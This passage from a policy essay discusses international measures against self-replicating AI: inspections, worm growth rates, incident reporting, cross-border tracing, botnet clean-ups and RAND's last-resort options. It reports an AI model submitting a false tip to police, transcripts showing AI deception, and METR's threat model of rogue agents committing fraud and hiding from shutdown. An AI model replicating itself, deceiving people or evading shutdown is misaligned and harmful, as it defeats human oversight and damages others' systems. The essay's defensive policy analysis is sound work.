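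Neither the US nor the Chinese government will find the other country's evaluation reports reassuring. Governments could make the reports more useful by making evaluators a legal requirement, exchanging their results through national institutes, and later letting each institute send an observer to the other's tests. This seems the most practical place to start. A small US-China panel could handle disputes, and a UN body could later bring in all other countries. The drawback is that separate bodies can work against each other. Cihon and colleagues mention that the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, long encouraged chemicals that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. One AI body might likewise promote the open models that another is trying to restrict.

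### States that stay outside

Members can use trade restrictions to press other states to join. MAGIC's members would refuse to export AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking machines to non-members or to members that break the rules. The Montreal Protocol combined trade restrictions against outsiders with money for poorer members, and every UN member state eventually joined. Trade restrictions work less well for AI because they do not affect public model weights or the chips that outsiders already own.

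Partial membership may therefore be worth offering. A state that refuses foreign inspectors might still agree to answer a query within two days and to switch off a confirmed copy. Cihon and colleagues argue that powerful states can accept parts of an agreement when they would refuse the whole. But states could take the hotline and the technical help and never move on to inspections, so the more valuable benefits, such as chips and early test results, should go only to those that admit inspectors.

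### The case that this is unrealistic

In the article on AI and biological weapons where he recalls the Sudan bombing, James Lewis describes calls for an international agreement as "disconnected from reality". Most of his argument also applies to AI replication.

Lewis thinks rivals first need a shared sense of danger. American and Soviet leaders remembered the Second World War and had come close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and this common experience made negotiation possible. AI has produced nothing comparable. The parties must also agree that they need to act on the danger. Lewis finds China and Russia unwilling to discuss AI risks seriously, and thinks China believes it can manage them without pausing development. Better technology does not solve this, because governments must still consent to every technical safeguard.

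Lewis also doubts that negotiators could find the right group of countries. Lewis argues that every additional party makes agreement harder, so the UN is the wrong place to begin, and that company executives should not have equal standing with governments in the talks. But talks between the United States and China would not stay bilateral for long, since Russia, Europe and perhaps India would want to join. The United States has also lost the habit of negotiating formal agreements with its opponents, and few governments are interested in such agreements.

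China may negotiate without wanting an agreement. It could use the talks to slow down American companies, and Lewis recalls that in earlier talks on conventional arms, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Verification is also difficult when equipment has innocent uses as well as dangerous ones. Officials once considered restricting breweries because brewing equipment can produce biological weapons, and rented servers have even more innocent uses than breweries do.

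In the CFR article, Gordon Goldstein is more sympathetic to AI arms control but not much more hopeful about it. He thinks it may be imperative, and that Anthropic has understated both the dangers and the extraordinary barriers to controlling them.

Lewis is probably right that the United States and China will not soon accept each other's inspectors in their best laboratories, but some of Lewis's other points are weaker when applied to replication. The article appeared on 31 August, three weeks before the two governments began their new AI dialogue and agreed on an incident channel. Neither step imposes limits, but the first agreements after the Cuban missile crisis were also modest. The hotline and the partial ban on nuclear tests both came in 1963, and more ambitious arms treaties followed later.

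Both sides have good reason to worry that thresholds will be slanted against them. A limit on training compute would mainly restrict American companies, which do the largest training runs, while a limit on publishing weights would mainly restrict Chinese ones. Negotiators could pair the two limits so that each side gives something up. Rules based on ability would also help because, as Stauffacher points out, they apply equally to every country's models, although countries could still argue over the pass mark.

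Amodei's third step would directly test Lewis's view. After companies admit evaluators and democracies agree on common standards, democratic governments would approach authoritarian ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that Amodei would begin with agreements that benefit everyone, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Lewis dismisses that same agreement. A ban on uncontrolled replication might be an easier start, since an AI replicating out of control, unlike a biological weapon, doesn't promise its owner an advantage over an enemy.

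Drafting an inspection procedure now can still be useful, despite the lack of interest today. Hatz describes research on the years from 1944 to 1951, when leaders seriously discussed plans for nuclear control that would have seemed naive at any other time. Such periods are short, and most of the plans failed. If a serious AI incident creates another such period, governments will have little time to design an inspection procedure, and they will be more likely to agree on one that Chinese and American engineers have already tested together.

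## Finding and stopping a system that is already copying itself

An inspection can deal with an unauthorised copy while it runs in one building. If copies are already spreading between countries, governments have to detect them, report them to one another, and trace, disconnect and clean the machines running them, all while the system keeps copying itself. How long governments have to do this depends on how fast the number of copies grows.

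### How fast copies could spread

An AI worm that has infected eight devices, the number in Zhou and Freeman's test network, would need about 17 doublings to reach a million, since a million is 125,000 times eight and 2^17 is about 131,000. That would take about 51 days if the number of infected devices doubled every three days, which fits their estimate of "days", or about 17 days if it doubled daily.

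The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* copied itself to 20 machines in a week, doubling every 1.6 days. It ran on a network full of known flaws, so a worm on the open internet might spread more slowly. But the test worm had only 33 machines to infect and may have been running out of them.

If the number of devices infected by a worm doubles every three days, it rises by about 26 percent a day. Defenders then have to clean about a fifth of all infected devices each day to keep the number steady. That means cleaning about two devices a day when eight are infected, and about 200,000 a day when a million are. If the number doubles daily, defenders have to clean half of all infected devices each day.

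### Noticing that something is spreading

Bollinger and colleagues list 12 signs that an AI system may be out of control and rate each by how easily outsiders can monitor it and how much it would reveal. Unexpected connections or replication across infrastructure would reveal a lot, but outsiders can seldom see them. The rating for ease of monitoring rises from low to high if a regulator can obtain the companies' records. This is a good reason for an agreement to require such access, particularly as one expert they interviewed thought AI companies were "deeply unlikely" to share safety data voluntarily.

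Several signs could point to replication, but all of them have innocent or at least more ordinary explanations:

| Sign | Who could see it | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A very large file moving between machines | Cloud company, network operator | A small model is no bigger than a film |
| Unexplained new servers or chip use | Developer, cloud company | Ordinary software also starts servers automatically |
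| Many machines behaving like a swarm of bots | Internet provider, security firm | Conventional malware does the same |
| A security hole that closes just after a break-in | Owner, security firm | Human attackers also lock out their rivals |
| Recurring quirks, such as stray emojis in system messages | Anyone who has a sample | A system can change its habits |

Automatic alarms for "unusual behaviour" have a poor record. A security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that "we never really succeeded at that", and that human-written descriptions of known threats had worked better. The first country to capture a copy should therefore quickly send the others a description of it, including the model it runs, the files it installs and the addresses it contacts. Even though the worm may generate a new attack for each target, the description can still help identify it, because it has to install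 a language model, which would be unusual on a device such as a television box.

The public can help detect some kinds of AI misbehaviour by sharing chatbot transcripts. Bollinger and colleagues describe how the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 transcripts that users had posted online and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. These were signs of deception and disobedience in conversations, and none was evidence of an AI system operating independently. This method would probably miss a worm on household devices, because the owners would have no conversations with it to share. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a model running entirely on local hardware leaves almost no outside traces.

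Detection is harder across borders because the companies that hold the records are subject to different laws. The European Union usually treats internet addresses as personal data and restricts sending them abroad. Many countries also limit how closely a network operator may inspect its customers' traffic. An agreement could let the parties exchange technical details of an infection without sharing the contents of anyone's messages.

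### Reporting it within a day

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October as one of several unintended actions during its evaluations and internal use. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

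The incident was minor, involving a single false tip and no self-copying. But Anthropic was running the model itself and had good reason to look for such behaviour. If a company can take two months to notice it under those conditions, the owner of a hijacked server may take longer. In two months, a worm that doubles every three days could spread from eight devices to eight million, if it found that many to infect.

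Existing reporting duties are too slow or too narrow to help stop a system that is already copying itself. The EU's code of practice allows five days for a first report when weights leave a developer's systems. California allows 15 days for most critical incidents and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but many cases of replication would not count as incidents there. In both places, the company reports to its own regulator, which has no treaty duty to warn a country where the copies may be running.

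The rules for reporting nuclear accidents are a better model. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union did not announce the accident for two days, and by then workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others of an accident that may spread significant radiation across a border. The duty applies once harm abroad is possible, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

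A replication agreement could require a developer or cloud company to tell its government within 24 hours of finding a running copy that it cannot explain and cannot promptly stop. The government would then have a few hours to warn all the other parties. Failing to report would be an offence. The first notice should be allowed to contain errors and should not count as an admission of fault, because a company that expects a fine for reporting will want to investigate quietly first.

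Each party should have an office that must examine credible reports from victims and reply to them, even if a report comes from a small business in another country. Public databases of AI incidents already exist, but Bollinger and colleagues point out that no mechanism commits governments or companies to investigate what people file there. A victim's report may be the only outside evidence of a copy running on local hardware.

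### Tracing machines in other countries

Investigators can start with one infected machine and work outwards. Its logs may record where the copy came from and which machines it contacted next. A cloud company can identify the account behind a rented server, and an internet provider can match an IP address to a household. Police can compel both to hand over records, but usually only in their own country.

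Police normally get records from abroad by sending a request through the two governments, and a court in the other country may have to approve it. An American presidential review group found in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Members of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime run 24-hour contact points that can quickly ask a foreign company to preserve its data, but obtaining the data can still require a request through the governments.

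The EU now has a much faster legal process. Since August 2026, an authority in one member state has been able to order a service provider in another to hand over electronic evidence within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. The table compares these delays with the growth of a worm that starts on eight devices.

| Delay | Example | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every day |
|---|---|---|---|
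| 8 hours | EU emergency order | 9 devices | 10 devices |
| 5 days | First report under the EU code | 25 | 256 |
| 10 days | Ordinary EU order | 81 | 8,192 |
| 2 months | The Philadelphia tip | 8.4 million | Every device it can infect |
| 10 months | Average request to the US in 2013 | Every device it can infect | Every device it can infect |

These numbers assume that nobody acts in the meantime and that the worm doesn't run short of targets until late. They also understate the problem, because each request reveals only the next machine in the chain. A trail that crosses four borders would take four ten-day requests, or 40 days.

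Emergency procedures may not apply when a system first starts copying itself, which is when they would help most. A 2022 protocol to the Budapest Convention speeds up cooperation in emergencies, which it defines as situations that pose a significant and imminent risk to a person's life or safety. A worm that has infected a few hundred television boxes may not meet this definition, because it has not yet endangered anyone. An agreement should therefore treat confirmed uncontrolled replication as an emergency in itself.

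China is not a party to the Budapest Convention. In October 2025 it was among the first to sign a separate UN cybercrime convention that also provides for contact points, but the United States did not sign. When a trail leads from one of these two countries to the other, the incident channel they announced in September 2026 may be the quickest way to send a warning. The channel will help only if the official who receives the warning can order a Chinese or American company to act.

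### Disconnecting the copies

Several parties can disconnect a copy, but each controls only part of the network. The developer can stop copies on its own servers and cancel any passwords they use. A cloud company can suspend an account, and an internet provider can isolate a customer's connection. Police can seize a server, usually with a court order. Only the state where a company operates can force it to cooperate.

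These powers generally apply only within a country's own borders. Under a rule in force since 2016, an American judge can issue one warrant for infected computers in many parts of the United States, but the warrant gives the FBI no authority over computers in Brazil. If the FBI accessed them anyway, even just to delete a worm, Brazil could reasonably regard this as a violation of its sovereignty.

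Each party to the agreement could give one authority the power to disconnect machines in its territory within, say, 12 hours of another party's notice. The notice would have to include technical evidence that the receiving authority can check. A state that sends a careless notice should pay for the damage, because cutting off the wrong server could close a shop or stop a factory. Critical services such as hospitals would need a separate procedure, in which technicians isolate the infected machine and keep the rest running.

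Authorities can gain time by first disconnecting the machines that others rely on. In the Toronto worm experiment, cutting off a machine that ran the model would have left the weaker machines that relied on it unable to plan new attacks until they found a replacement. Authorities should also try to disconnect all the machines within the same hour, since a capable system that loses them one by one could move to others. They should copy a machine's memory and logs before switching it off, if they can do so quickly.

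Governments may want to know who launched the system before they cooperate. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a crisis exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants played senior American officials advising the president. Attribution emerged as a key need for shaping the international response. Officials considering retaliation understandably want attribution first, but they don't need it to disconnect a server.

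### Cleaning up after botnets

Police have experience with botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices. One of the largest was Emotet, which criminals used to install other malware. German police began investigating it in August 2018. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries, including Germany, the United States and Ukraine, took control of its several hundred servers around the world. They used the servers to send infected computers a file that cut them off from the criminals and, in April, removed Emotet. The US Justice Department estimated that Emotet had infected 1.6 million computers in the ten months before the takeover.

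The Emotet takedown was about as successful as an international takedown gets, and it took almost two and a half years. By November 2021, Emotet was back. The police had cleaned the infected computers but had not caught everyone who knew how to run it, and its operators had begun to rebuild it with the help of another botnet, TrickBot.

A later case shows how borders limit the clean-up. In September 2023, the French security firm Sekoia paid $7 for control of an abandoned internet address. Computers infected with a version of the PlugX worm were still contacting it, and over six months it received connections from about 2.5 million different addresses in some 170 countries. Sekoia could have sent a command that made the worm delete itself, but that would have meant altering computers worldwide without permission, so it left the decision to each government.

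By the end of 2024, 34 countries had asked for data on their PlugX infections and 22 had expressed interest in the clean-up, but only ten had a legal arrangement for it. The campaign sent its removal command to 5,539 addresses. The FBI, working with French authorities, deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers under a series of warrants. The worm could also survive on USB sticks that were not plugged in during the clean-up.

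Cleaning up an AI worm would probably be harder. Emotet and PlugX both received commands from servers, so whoever controlled the servers could send a command to stop the malware. A worm that carries its own model doesn't need a server. Its victims would have to wipe or replace their devices, or install an update from the manufacturer, which makers of cheap television boxes often don't provide. If the owners don't also fix the security hole, the worm can reinfect their devices the same day.

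Governments could at least settle the legal question beforehand. Each party could agree to have its own authority run a jointly tested removal tool on infected machines in its territory, and pass the law this requires. Owners would receive a notice, and the tool would leave their files alone. If governments had already agreed to this for PlugX, Sekoia would not have had to wait while they worked out whether they could allow the removal.

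### Whether defenders can keep up

Hardware speed is one limit on growth. An attack that needs 20,000 tokens of planning would take about 14 hours at the 0.39 tokens a second that Anthropic's researchers measured on television boxes. Faster devices or a more efficient model would shorten that time.

Moving the weights also takes time, but much less for small models. A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits takes up 4 gigabytes, which a home connection with an upload speed of 10 megabits a second can send in under an hour. The trillion-parameter model at 4 bits would take more than four days. Live Science quotes a security expert who considers replication by the strongest models infeasible for now because of the resources they need. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would also probably attract attention. Neither obstacle offers much protection against a small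 model on a home computer.

A worm also needs a way to break into computers. The *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, identifies "elite exploits" as the main bottleneck. These are attacks that work on widely used software, need no action by the user and give the attacker extensive control of the machine. GovAI's risk model and its 2025 pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters suggest that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop such exploits, worms that damage data would plausibly cause billions of dollars of additional harm a year.

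That bottleneck protects computers whose owners install updates, but it does little for devices with no password, which a worm can enter without an exploit. It may also be weakening, since the survey came before the release of Claude Mythos, and strong hacking skills have since become available in GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download.

Jack Clark (*Import AI 467*, 2026) suggests that people may need to release AI agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells against hostile ones. Such agents could search for infected machines at any hour and clean them faster than human teams. They could also run on whole data centres, while a worm has only the machines it can hijack. However, companies have to pay for every hour their defensive agents run, while a worm uses other people's hardware and electricity for free, an asymmetry that Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*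 calls "brutal".

A defensive agent that enters computers without their owners' consent would itself breach the revised clause against uncontrolled replication. It could also do harm, as the Welchia worm did in 2003. Welchia removed another worm, called Blaster, and installed the missing security update, but it produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including the US Navy's. An agreement should therefore allow defensive agents only on machines whose owners or governments have consented, with a fixed limit on copies and a date by which the agents must stop.

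METR's Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes considered more capable rogue agents in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). These agents earn money, for example through email fraud, and use it to acquire chips. They found no decisive barrier to the agents multiplying to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers. They also thought the agents could spread across hidden groups of computers that authorities would find very hard to shut down. This is a judgement about future systems, and nobody has seen it happen. But it suggests that defenders have the best chance of stopping the agents in the first days, when the agents have little money and few machines.

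### Measures of last resort

If ordinary disconnection fails, a government might consider acting against the whole internet or the hardware connected to it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone. The study assumes an AI system that has spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe, so its options would be far too destructive to use against a smaller threat, such as a worm on television boxes.

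The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. Even then, data centre walls might protect many of the most important machines. The attack could destroy power grids that people need to survive, and other nuclear states would probably mistake it for the start of a war.

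Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but still very harmful, because hospitals, banks and power companies depend on it. It would also be hard. The United States might be able to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are headquartered there. But stored copies of the address list would keep much of the internet working for about a day, and an AI system could use numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would mean disabling more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links.

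Even a successful shutdown would leave every existing copy running. Vermeer notes that people would then have to coordinate the clean-up without the internet.

Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI tools. One kind would spread to infected machines and use up their computing power, and another would find the rogue system and delete it. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. A tool independent enough to defeat the rogue system might be hard to control, but a strictly limited one might lose to it.

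None of the three options looks reliable, and Vermeer concludes that prevention and advance planning matter more. The study deliberately excludes local measures such as isolating a network or cutting power to one data centre. With planning, many governments could take such measures simultaneously, with far less disruption than a global shutdown. They could rehearse with a harmless program on volunteers' servers in several countries and measure how long each authority takes to find and disconnect it. A country that took nine days could then fix the law or the wrong telephone number that delayed it.
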